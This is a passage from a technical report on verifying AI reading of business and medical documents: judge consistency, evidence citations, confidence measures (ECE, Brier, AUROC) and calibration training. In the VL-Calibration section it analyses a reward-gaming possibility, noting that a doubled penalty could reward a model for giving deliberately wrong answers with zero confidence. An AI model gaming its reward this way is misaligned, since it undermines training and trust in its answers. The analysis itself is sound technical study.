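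The researchers also tested the Qwen judges on reasoning written by models from three other families. Accuracy on 3DSRBench rose by 2.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 2.9 when Qwen judged its own reasoning, so using a judge from a different family gave no consistent benefit. Final accuracy was about 59% for all four families, with results within a quarter of a point of each other. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it may equally mean that the judges' own ability limits accuracy.

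### The same verdict with different evidence

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) shows why running a judge several times to see whether its verdict changes isn't enough to test it. In this text-only study, four models judged 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements against a list of rules, and each judge repeated every evaluation 90 times with its randomness setting at zero. For each rule, the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict and a justification.

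The judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. But when the rule was a word limit, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of the justifications for one type of document and 30% for the other. A judge might cite 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. A text has only one word count, so for the first type of document at most about a fifth of the cited counts can have been right. The cited evidence was much more stable when the judge only had to find particular items in the text. For example, it was the same in 96% of runs for a rule requiring at least two project examples.

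The figures measure how consistent each judge was with itself, not whether different judges agreed or their verdicts were correct. Some instability is harmless, since a judge can give any of several good reasons for calling a tone motivating.

With delivery notes, the equivalent would be a judge that approves "delivered in January" every time but cites 3 January in one run and 8 January in another. A firm would catch this only if it recorded the cited date as well as the verdict. Shergadwala recommends using code for every rule that code can decide and keeping language model judges for matters such as tone.

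### What a program can settle

Once a model has extracted the values from a delivery note, code can do most of the remaining work. It can multiply quantity by price and compare the result with the total, check whether a date falls after 31 December, and look up the invoice number in the ledger. Like a text search, code gives the same result every time.

However, the result is only as reliable as the values the program receives. If the model misreads 3 January as 3 December, the program will put the delivery in December, correctly applying its rule to the wrong date. Even a mathematical proof that the program is correct would show only that the month follows from the date it received, not that the model read the date correctly.

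Some misreadings create inconsistencies that a program can detect. If a note lists 12 pallets at £45 and a total of £540, a model that reads 12 as 17 will calculate £765, which doesn't match the stated total. Dates usually can't be checked this way, though a program could flag a delivery that seems to come 26 days before its invoice. Misreading 3 January as 8 January would probably pass every test of this kind.

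Matching against the ledger can even make things worse. If the ledger wrongly puts a sale in December and the model misreads the January stamp as December, the match will appear to confirm both errors. The carrier's own record is a better check on the date.

Turning a question into code can also introduce mistakes. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) survey formal methods for fact-checking, by which they mean techniques that produce something a second, independent tool could check, such as a logical derivation. Among 121 works, they found none that formally specified how to put a claim into checkable form. Auditors have a similar problem with "delivered before the year-end". Somebody has to decide what counts as delivery if the goods arrived in two loads, or if the driver's signature and the warehouse stamp have different dates. A program that tests the wrong date will still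 run without an error.

Code may be most useful for comparing two separate readings. One model extracts the date, a second reader extracts it without seeing the first result, and a program sends any mismatch to a person. Hiding the first result seems sensible because Lyu and colleagues found that, on photographs, all ten models they tested corrected a false statement inserted into their reasoning less often when it began with "Looking at the image" than when it appeared without those words. They studied models continuing their own reasoning, not judging another's, but a judge that first sees "Looking at the scan, the stamp reads 8 January" could well be swayed in the same way. In *VERDICT*, the visual judge always sees the claim it has to check.

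### Linking each claim to its evidence

An evidence link can be a box around a stamp on page 2 of a document or the relevant seconds of a phone call. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can supply such links for video and audio. In its benchmark, MuRGAt, a model must answer a question and cite a source and time, such as the soundtrack from 0:42 to 0:46, for every claim about something observable in the recording.

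To score an answer, a model picks out the checkable sentences, leaving out inferences. Coverage is the share of those sentences that have a citation. Another model splits the cited sentences into single facts, and a third decides whether the cited segments support each fact and whether every segment is relevant. The attribution score combines these support and relevance results, so an answer can't score well by citing the whole video for every sentence. The overall MuRGAt score multiplies coverage by attribution.

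| Model and benchmark | Right answers | Coverage | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, WorldSense | 66.2% | 95.9% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, WorldSense | 70.0% | 78.3% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Video-MMMU | 86.0% | 88.2% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Video-MMMU | 86.0% | 63.4% | 67.3% |

On Video-MMMU, a set of questions about lectures, the two models were equally accurate, but Gemini 3 Pro left far more of its claims uncited. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how easily a person could check the answers.

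Wan and colleagues report that strong models often give right answers with wrong citations, but they measure answers and citations separately and give no rate for the combination. Their figures do allow a rough upper limit on the attribution score for right answers. On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro had an attribution score of 67.3%, and 14% of its answers were wrong. If every answer counts equally towards that score and the wrong answers had no valid citations, the right answers would average 78% (67.3 ÷ 0.86). If the wrong answers had some valid citations, the right answers would average less, so faulty citations must have been common among right answers.

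Even that may be too high, because people who scored the same model's citations on ten other Video-MMMU questions gave it only 24.8% for attribution. Ten questions are too few to settle this, but the automatic scores also correlated less well with human scores on whether the evidence supported the claim (0.59) and whether the citations were relevant (0.65) than on coverage (0.97). The automatic graders were all Gemini models, so they may share some errors with the models in the table.

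A program can catch some bad citations without any judgement, by checking which inputs the model received. For example, models that could process only pictures still cited the soundtrack in up to 31.6% of their references.

Improving a model's links to evidence can lower its accuracy. When Gemini 3 Flash worked through a structured program with checks along the way, its MuRGAt score on WorldSense rose by 9.6 points on average, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Adding citations after the answer leaves accuracy unchanged. This helped Gemini 3 Pro on WorldSense, which mostly tests recognition, but on Video-MMMU its attribution fell from 67.3% to 43.7%. The researchers noticed that models citing afterwards tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to arbitrary moments in the video.

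Even a correct link doesn't show that the model used the evidence, as the experiments with swapped image crops suggested. A box around the stamp still lets a second reader read that part of the original scan at full size, avoiding misreadings caused by the reduced copy. But if the box is around the wrong stamp, such as the one the post room added when the note arrived at head office, both readers may report the same wrong date and the program will find no mismatch.

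## How confidence is measured, and how well it matches accuracy

A low confidence score might still flag a wrong date that two readers agree on, if the score tends to be lower when the model is wrong. To estimate how many errors remain in a batch, a firm also needs the score to match how often the model is right.

### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest measure is stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the prompt asks the model to give with its answer. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that this number may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the question, not only how uncertain the model is.

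Token probabilities are the model's own estimates of how likely each token is to come next, and the software can return them for the tokens the model picked. If "3" got 0.60 and "8" got most of the rest, the digit is doubtful. Combining several tokens into one score can hide this doubt. Suppose a date takes four tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99. Their product is 0.58, but their geometric mean, a common choice because it doesn't penalise long answers, is 0.87. A chain of thought can hide the doubt completely. Once the model has written "the stamp reads 8 January" in its reasoning, the final answer only copies that date, so its tokens will probably have probabilities close to 1.

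The third source is agreement among repeated samples. The firm asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and uses the share of answers that match the most common one as the confidence. If four out of five answers give the same date, the confidence is 0.8. The computation required depends on how much the model writes each time. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) counted 29 output tokens for ten short answers to a closed question, about as many as for one answer with a stated confidence (26). When the model reasoned before each answer, ten samples took 1,462 tokens.

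### What a customer of a hosted model can see

Any customer can ask a model to state its confidence or send it the same question several times. Token probabilities are harder to get from the leading vendors. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, they are available only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and requesting them with any other setting returns an error. OpenAI lists settings from "low" to "max" for GPT-6 Astra, but not "none", so if the same rule applies, Astra's customers can't get token probabilities. Anthropic's interface for calling Claude from software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for token probabilities, according to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

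Forum posts by two developers suggest further gaps, though each describes only one user's experience. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that token probabilities for Google's Gemini were available through an older interface but not through the newer one. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that OpenAI's models returned an empty list of token probabilities whenever the output had to follow a fixed format, as it often must when a firm extracts fields from documents.

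A customer of a frontier model will often have only stated confidence and repeated samples to measure confidence with. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can also see the token probabilities and internal activations.

### Three measures and one example

Suppose a model reads the date on each of 100 delivery notes. It gives 80 of the dates a confidence of 0.9 and gets 60 of those right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 10 right.

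Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence − accuracy|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by each group's share of the total. If a model gives 80% of its answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives the other 20% at 0.6 confidence and gets 50% of them right, its ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

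The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) Σ (p − y)²

Here it is (60 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.9² + 10 × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6²) ÷ 100 = 0.22. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

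AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 600 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,300. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC = (600 + 650) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.60. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a ranking no better than chance would score 0.5.

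A second model that also gets 70 dates right but always gives a confidence of 0.70 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21, both better than the first model's. Its AUROC would be 0.5 because every pair is tied, so its confidence scores wouldn't help a reviewer choose which notes to check. A reviewer with time for 20 notes would find about six errors by picking at random. With the first model, the reviewer would check the 20 notes at 0.6 and find ten errors.

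ECE also depends on the grouping. If 16 of those 20 low-confidence dates had been right, ECE would be 0.16 with two groups but 0.08 with a single group, because the model's underconfidence on the 20 would partly cancel its overconfidence on the 80. This is one reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score. The other is that a model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right. But the Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and ranking into one number, so it can't replace the other two.

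### The brain-MRI audit

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, August 2026) is one of the most direct tests of stated confidence on images. The study tested six open models on 4,102 images. Of these, 4,032 were single slices from the brain scans of 250 people, 150 treated for a brain tumour and 100 healthy. The other 70 were controls, either photographs of other things or random noise.

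The models answered up to five multiple-choice questions per image: which scanning sequence produced it, from which direction it shows the brain, whether it shows a brain, whether a tumour is visible, and on which side. They also stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct answers from the scans' records and from experts' existing outlines of the tumours. They counted a tumour as visible only if it appeared in the slice shown.

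| Model | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Mean confidence when wrong | Wrong at 80% confidence or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 0.307 | 0.311 | 96.8% | 33.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 0.381 | 0.389 | 94.9% | 42.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.361 | 0.371 | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 81.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 0.404 | 0.405 | 92.2% | 46.2% |
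| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 0.361 | 0.355 | 84.4% | 35.7% |

Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when wrong. It got 33% of its answers wrong, and practically all of those errors had a confidence of 80% or more. So did at least 98% of the errors made by MedGemma, InternVL and Gemma-3. A rule that sent every answer with confidence below 80% to a person would therefore have caught almost none of these models' mistakes.

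Every model would also have had a better Brier score if it had always stated its own overall accuracy as its confidence, regardless of the image. For Gemma-4-12B, a constant 67% would have scored 0.22 instead of 0.31. The audit does not report AUROC, so it is unclear how well small differences in stated confidence, such as 92% versus 97%, separated right answers from wrong ones.

The questions varied a lot in difficulty. The five general models could nearly always tell a brain from something else, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each possible answer) of 0.91 to 0.99. When asked which side the tumour was on, all six models were close to guessing, scoring 0.23 to 0.35 where chance is 0.25. Even so, Gemma-4-12B skipped only 0.4% of the questions, and the other five models answered them all.

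MedGemma, a version of Gemma-3-4B trained further on medical material, detected tumours better than the original (0.58 against 0.46). However, it was worse at recognising that an image wasn't a brain, and its confidence when wrong was slightly higher.

The audit tested small models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on single slices, whereas a radiologist would look at a whole scan. Gemma-4-12B also has no separate visual encoder, so its combination of accuracy and overconfidence doesn't show that better models are generally more overconfident. The audit does show that accuracy can improve without confidence estimates improving.

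### Chest X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models, two of them commercial, on 856 chest X-rays. They asked each model for a full description, a yes-or-no answer about one finding, and a list of possible diagnoses, and to state its confidence each time. They counted a response as wrong if it invented a finding or missed one.

| Model | ECE |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.113 |
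| BiomedCLIP | 0.181 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.282 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.411 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.725 |

The sixth model, InternVL2, gave too few readable confidence figures to score. Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of 100% in 89% of its responses, and about three quarters of those responses contained an error.

Gemini's low ECE offers limited reassurance because 71% of its responses contained errors, the same rate as GPT-5.1's. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so if both figures cover the same responses, Gemini's average confidence was at most about 40%, which is fairly low, in keeping with its high error rate.

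A single confidence figure for a whole report is also ambiguous. If a report makes ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A model's "95%" might refer to the typical claim, but Wang and Li scored the whole response. This may partly explain GPT-5.1's poor result, since it made errors in 97% of its diagnosis lists but in only 30% of its yes-or-no answers. A firm that extracts ten fields from an invoice should ask for a confidence figure for each one.

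### Rescaling the scores afterwards

In a study published in April 2026, Byun and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of medical questions, mostly about radiology images. All eight were overconfident, with confidence, measured by agreement among 20 samples, exceeding accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. Size made little difference to this gap. Qwen3-VL answered 56% of questions correctly with 2 billion parameters and 65% with 32 billion, but the gap stayed at about 30 points. Asking the models to reason first, or warning them about wrong answers, didn't reliably help either.

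What did help was correcting the scores afterwards. If a model is right 75% of the time when it says 90%, a program can simply replace 90% with 75%. The firm needs a set of checked answers to work out the correction, but it doesn't need to change the model or even have access to it. One common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × c + d))

Here *c* is the original confidence, and a program fits *a* and *d* to the checked answers. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, Platt scaling cut the average ECE of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 0.419 to 0.042. The remaining error depends on how the answers are grouped, and it was 0.100 when Byun and colleagues used groups with equal numbers of answers.

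AUROC didn't change because it depends only on how the answers rank by score, and a strictly increasing curve (one with a positive *a*) preserves that ranking, including ties. In the delivery-note example, replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.50 lowers ECE from 0.14 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20. AUROC stays at about 0.60 because the same 20 notes, with the same ten errors among them, are still at the bottom of the list. Isotonic regression, another common method, can give two different scores the same new value, so it can change AUROC slightly.

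Better ranking requires new information about each answer. Byun and colleagues added a measure of how much the model's answers shift when someone alters the image slightly, *h*:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × c + b × h + d))

Two answers with the same stated confidence can now get different scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.771. The average gain across all eight models, both question types and both confidence types was 5.3 points. The method needs 20 extra answers per question. It reached nearly its full effect with only 100 to 200 checked examples, but worked less consistently on closed questions.

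### Invoices and order forms

Results on business documents are closer to the auditor's problem, and the usual confidence sources do only moderately well there. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, had GPT-4o, by now an old model, extract fields such as tax numbers and dates from real invoices. About 27% of the extractions were wrong. These are the results on the 267 fields that Kumar kept for testing:

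| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.705 |
| Stated confidence | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.692 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.075 | 0.183 | 0.744 |
| Trained classifier | 0.199 | 0.136 | 0.928 |

Always reporting 73% confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.20, so only agreement and the classifier improve on it. The classifier combines 40 signals. GPT-4o reads each invoice twice, once field by field and once by listing whatever values stand out. The signals include whether the two readings agree, whether text-recognition software finds the same value, and how sharp the image is at that spot. The classifier ranks answers far better than the other scores but has a worse ECE than simple agreement. Isotonic regression fixed this, cutting ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 while barely changing AUROC, from 0.928 to 0.926.

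Kumar's results also suggest that token probabilities contain more information than their average does. A classifier that used fuller statistics on these probabilities, including the lowest in each answer, reached an AUROC of 0.880 without any of the other signals.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, found the same weakness in newer models. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, they tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. Stated confidence and agreement among five samples had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.74. Agreement did no better overall than confidence stated once, though it took five times as many calls.

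The bank's researchers attribute this to systematic errors. Repeating a question exposes a mistake only if the model sometimes answers differently, and many extraction errors are the same every time. In one case, Gemini mistook the time a document was printed for its date of issue, with a confidence of 94%. Mistaking the post room's stamp for the date of delivery would be the same kind of error. The model reads the characters correctly in such cases, so a sharper scan or a second attempt is unlikely to help.

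Jin and colleagues added three kinds of check. The first tests legibility, including whether text-recognition software reads the same characters. The second compares the value's position with where that field appeared on earlier similar documents, which can expose a date taken from the wrong part of the page. The third applies rules, such as whether net and tax add up to the total, and checks whether a second model found the same value. A classifier trained on checked extractions combined all this into one score, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 or slightly higher, and gave the printing time a confidence of 8%. Jin and colleagues then used the score to set an approval threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

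The best figures come from the synthetic invoices, which are unusually clean and regular. The researchers acknowledge that the position check adds little when a supplier's layout is new. An auditor with delivery notes from hundreds of carriers could see new layouts often. The weak results for the models' own confidence may not apply to every model, since both models tested ran with reasoning switched off and extracted only 52% to 64% of the fields correctly.

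### Financial charts and documents

*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared seven confidence methods on five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Three methods use only the model's answers and probabilities. The other four are probes of the model's internal activations, trained on ordinary photographs and applied unchanged to financial material.

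The results on one benchmark of financial documents in English and Chinese show how much calibration and ranking can differ. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. In Self-Probing, the model is prompted to assess its answer. InternalInspector is one of the probes.

| Method | ECE, English | AUROC, English | ECE, Chinese | AUROC, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
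| P(True) | 0.325 | 0.737 | 0.353 | 0.774 |
| Self-Probing | 0.491 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.604 |
| InternalInspector | 0.124 | 0.589 | 0.180 | 0.506 |

P(True) ranked answers best but was badly overconfident. InternalInspector had a much lower ECE, but on the Chinese documents it was nearly useless for deciding which answers to check. Khanmohammadi and colleagues value calibration more than ranking, because a threshold on a calibrated score corresponds to a known error rate. That is reasonable for someone who can't recalibrate, but a firm with a few hundred checked answers can fix P(True)'s calibration by rescaling its scores. Rescaling would not improve InternalInspector's ranking.

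Across all the material, the three methods without probes had ECEs of 0.25 to 0.58. Self-Probing gave more than 80% confidence to between 87% and 94% of the wrong answers. P(True) had the highest AUROC most often, but in only eight of the 20 combinations of model and material. The figures in the table pool five models, so they partly reflect differences between models as well as between answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the methods' apparent robustness to the change of language disappeared when they analyzed each model separately.

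### Frontier models of 2026

Some leading models do much better. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six of them to read values from chart images made to look like screenshots or newspaper scans, and then to reason with those values. Each model answered 102 questions.

| Model | Right answers | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
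| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, and four other models were somewhat underconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol got only three of 102 answers wrong, which is too few to tell whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

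GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence matched its accuracy less well on harder work. Sánchez also gave the models questions that required combining facts from several text-only financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90% or above, with an average of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. When irrelevant files were added, the gap between confidence and accuracy for answers at 90% or above was about the same. Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. Its 97 answers at 90% or above had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. With the irrelevant files added, average confidence in that group was 93.5% and accuracy was 88.9%.

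Sánchez's grading program marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation, which made the models look more overconfident than they were. Accepting such variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 grades from wrong to right. GPT-5.6 Sol's real gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore probably somewhat smaller than 16 points.

The differences between models are just as large in tests on text alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately impossible to answer without special knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With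 Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best ECEs of the models tested on logical proofs, at 0.12 to 0.13. At its highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was below one percentage point.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the two models that Jin and colleagues used on invoices, had the worst Brier score (0.367) of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*. A bank that chose a better-calibrated model might therefore find stated confidence more useful than they did. But none of these studies reports ECE or AUROC for a leading model of late 2026 on scanned documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show that a model can be well calibrated on charts but poorly calibrated when it has to combine several documents.

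## Training models to state better confidence

Rescaling can lower confidence scores that are too high overall, but it doesn't make them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Training can improve both the overall level of the scores and how well they make that distinction. It requires changing the model's weights, so a firm that rents a hosted model depends on its vendor to do it.

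Training can also make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that text models tuned to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than base models without that tuning. Reinforcement learning can add to this. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. A right answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A lucky guess therefore scores as high as a careful reading, and a wrong answer scores the same whether the model stated 50% or 99% confidence.

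### Adding a penalty for misplaced confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the score:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 |
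| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 |

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 at a stated confidence of 0.70 and about 0.27 at 0.95.

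If a model earns one point for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty for bad confidence, its expected reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right and states its confidence honestly. For an answer with probability p of being right, honest confidence earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so a likelier answer always earns more. With the penalty alone, a model could do best by giving answers sure to be wrong with zero confidence, since these incur no penalty. The logarithmic penalty common in statistics can favor such answers even when correct answers are rewarded. Under that penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns zero.

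Damani and colleagues trained a text model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its ECE on such questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46. This error is still large, so the improvement in calibration carried over only partly. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its doubts lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

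### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

In April 2026, Xiao and colleagues adapted this reward to images in a method called VL-Calibration. The model first describes what it sees, then reasons to an answer, and gives each part its own confidence from 0 to 10. The method rescales these to a visual confidence *v* and a reasoning confidence *r* between 0 and 1, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

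c = 2vr ÷ (v + r)

Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that the stamp reads 3 January but only 0.3 confident that it has applied the right rule. The combined confidence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, (2 × 0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which is appropriate because one bad step can ruin the answer. It also worked best of the four formulas tested.

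However, if 0.9 were the probability of a correct reading and 0.3 the probability of sound reasoning given a correct reading, the probability that both steps are right would be 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, not the combined score of 0.45. Training fits the combined score to how often answers are right, so the separate scores are better for deciding what to recheck than for estimating error rates in reading and reasoning.

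Visual confidence is hard to train because nobody has labelled whether each description is correct. Xiao and colleagues estimate it from the model's token probabilities in two ways.

They first measure how much the description depends on the image. The software hides 80% of the image patches and recalculates the probabilities for the same description. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.9 with the full scan and 0.2 with most of it hidden, that word depends on the scan. The average difference over the description is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*. They then measure how undecided the model is between possible next tokens, using the average entropy, *H*. The two measures combine into

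visual certainty = log D − log H

The visual certainty score is high when the description depends on the image and the model is confident in its wording. This is only a proxy for a correct reading, since a model that confidently misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 could also score highly. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each of 1,500 descriptions was correct. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect description, the correct one had the higher score about 75% of the time.

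A further step converts visual certainty into a target *s* between 0 and 1 by comparing each description with others in the same training batch. An average description therefore gets a target of about 0.5, whether the model reads half the images correctly or nearly all of them. This is another reason not to treat visual confidence as a measure of how often the model reads images correctly.

The full reward is

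reward = y − 2(c − y)² − 0.4(v − s)²

The method also adjusts training word by word. When an answer scores below average for its question, training discourages the words in its description. It discourages words with low visual certainty by up to 10% more than usual, and words with high visual certainty by up to 10% less.

Doubling the Brier penalty removes the guarantee that Damani and colleagues proved. Leaving aside the visual term, an answer with probability p of being right and honestly stated confidence has an expected reward of p − 2p(1 − p), or 2p² − p. At p = 0.4, that is −0.08, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive a higher reward, 0. The model's accuracy rose in training, which suggests that it didn't learn to do this often, but anyone reusing these weights on very hard material should check for this behavior.

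### What VL-Calibration improved

These are averages over thirteen benchmarks, mostly in visual mathematics, for two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. The strongest earlier method was the reward from Damani and colleagues.

| Model | Training | Right answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None of these methods | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| 4B | Strongest earlier method | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
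| 4B | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |
| 8B | None of these methods | 61.0% | 0.401 | 0.553 |
| 8B | Strongest earlier method | 73.1% | 0.171 | 0.670 |
| 8B | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.071 | 0.764 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from reinforcement learning in general. On the 4B model, the earlier reward added 18.8 of the 21.1 points. VL-Calibration added the other 2.3 points and lowered ECE further, from 0.167 to 0.098. Asking for two scores without supervising the visual one lowered ECE only to 0.164.

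The rise in AUROC matters more to a reviewer than the fall in ECE, because rescaling could also have lowered ECE. Before training, the 4B model's confidence ranked its answers barely better than chance.

The improvement was uneven. On MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, the 4B model still had an ECE of 0.335 after training, about the same as with the earlier reward.

Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one set of maths problems. The untrained 4B model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. After VL-Calibration, the model's confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22, so it responded much more to the missing images.

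### Lower confidence when the image is worse

A faded scan is a subtler problem than a missing one. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually covered the key part of each image with noise. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence, calculated from token probabilities, hardly changed. Similarly, *MedQ-Deg* (2026) reports that models became more overconfident as the quality of medical images got worse.

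Du and colleagues responded by rewarding the model for a large difference in confidence between the original image and a noisy copy. They also add the model's confidence, c, to the reward when the answer is right and subtract it when the answer is wrong. Unlike the Brier penalty, this second reward encourages extreme confidence values. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, it averages 0.6c − 0.4c = 0.2c, which is highest at full confidence.

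In May 2026, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, proposed training on comparisons instead of setting a target for each score. If the model answers the same question several times, each right answer should have a confidence at least 0.05 higher than each wrong one. For a right answer *i* and a wrong answer *j*, the penalty is

max(0, 0.05 − (cᵢ − cⱼ))

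The other comparison is between a clean image and a damaged copy, which the researchers made with blur, noise and similar effects:

max(0, c_damaged − c_clean + required drop)

The required drop in confidence grows with the damage. Suppose the required drop is 0.09 for a moderately blurred delivery note. If the model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the penalty is 0.07. If it falls to 0.80, there is no penalty.

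The results compare this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on six multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over clean and damaged images. The last column shows the Brier score each newly trained model would get if it always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8% → 54.4% | 0.359 → 0.311 | 0.386 → 0.316 | 0.248 |
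| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% → 58.0% | 0.329 → 0.294 | 0.349 → 0.314 | 0.244 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6% → 63.4% | 0.330 → 0.284 | 0.342 → 0.300 | 0.232 |

All three models improved on every measure but remained badly overconfident, which the formulas help explain. A model that states 0.95 confidence in its right answers and 0.90 in its wrong ones satisfies the first comparison perfectly, even if only 60% of its answers are right. A firm would still have to rescale the scores.

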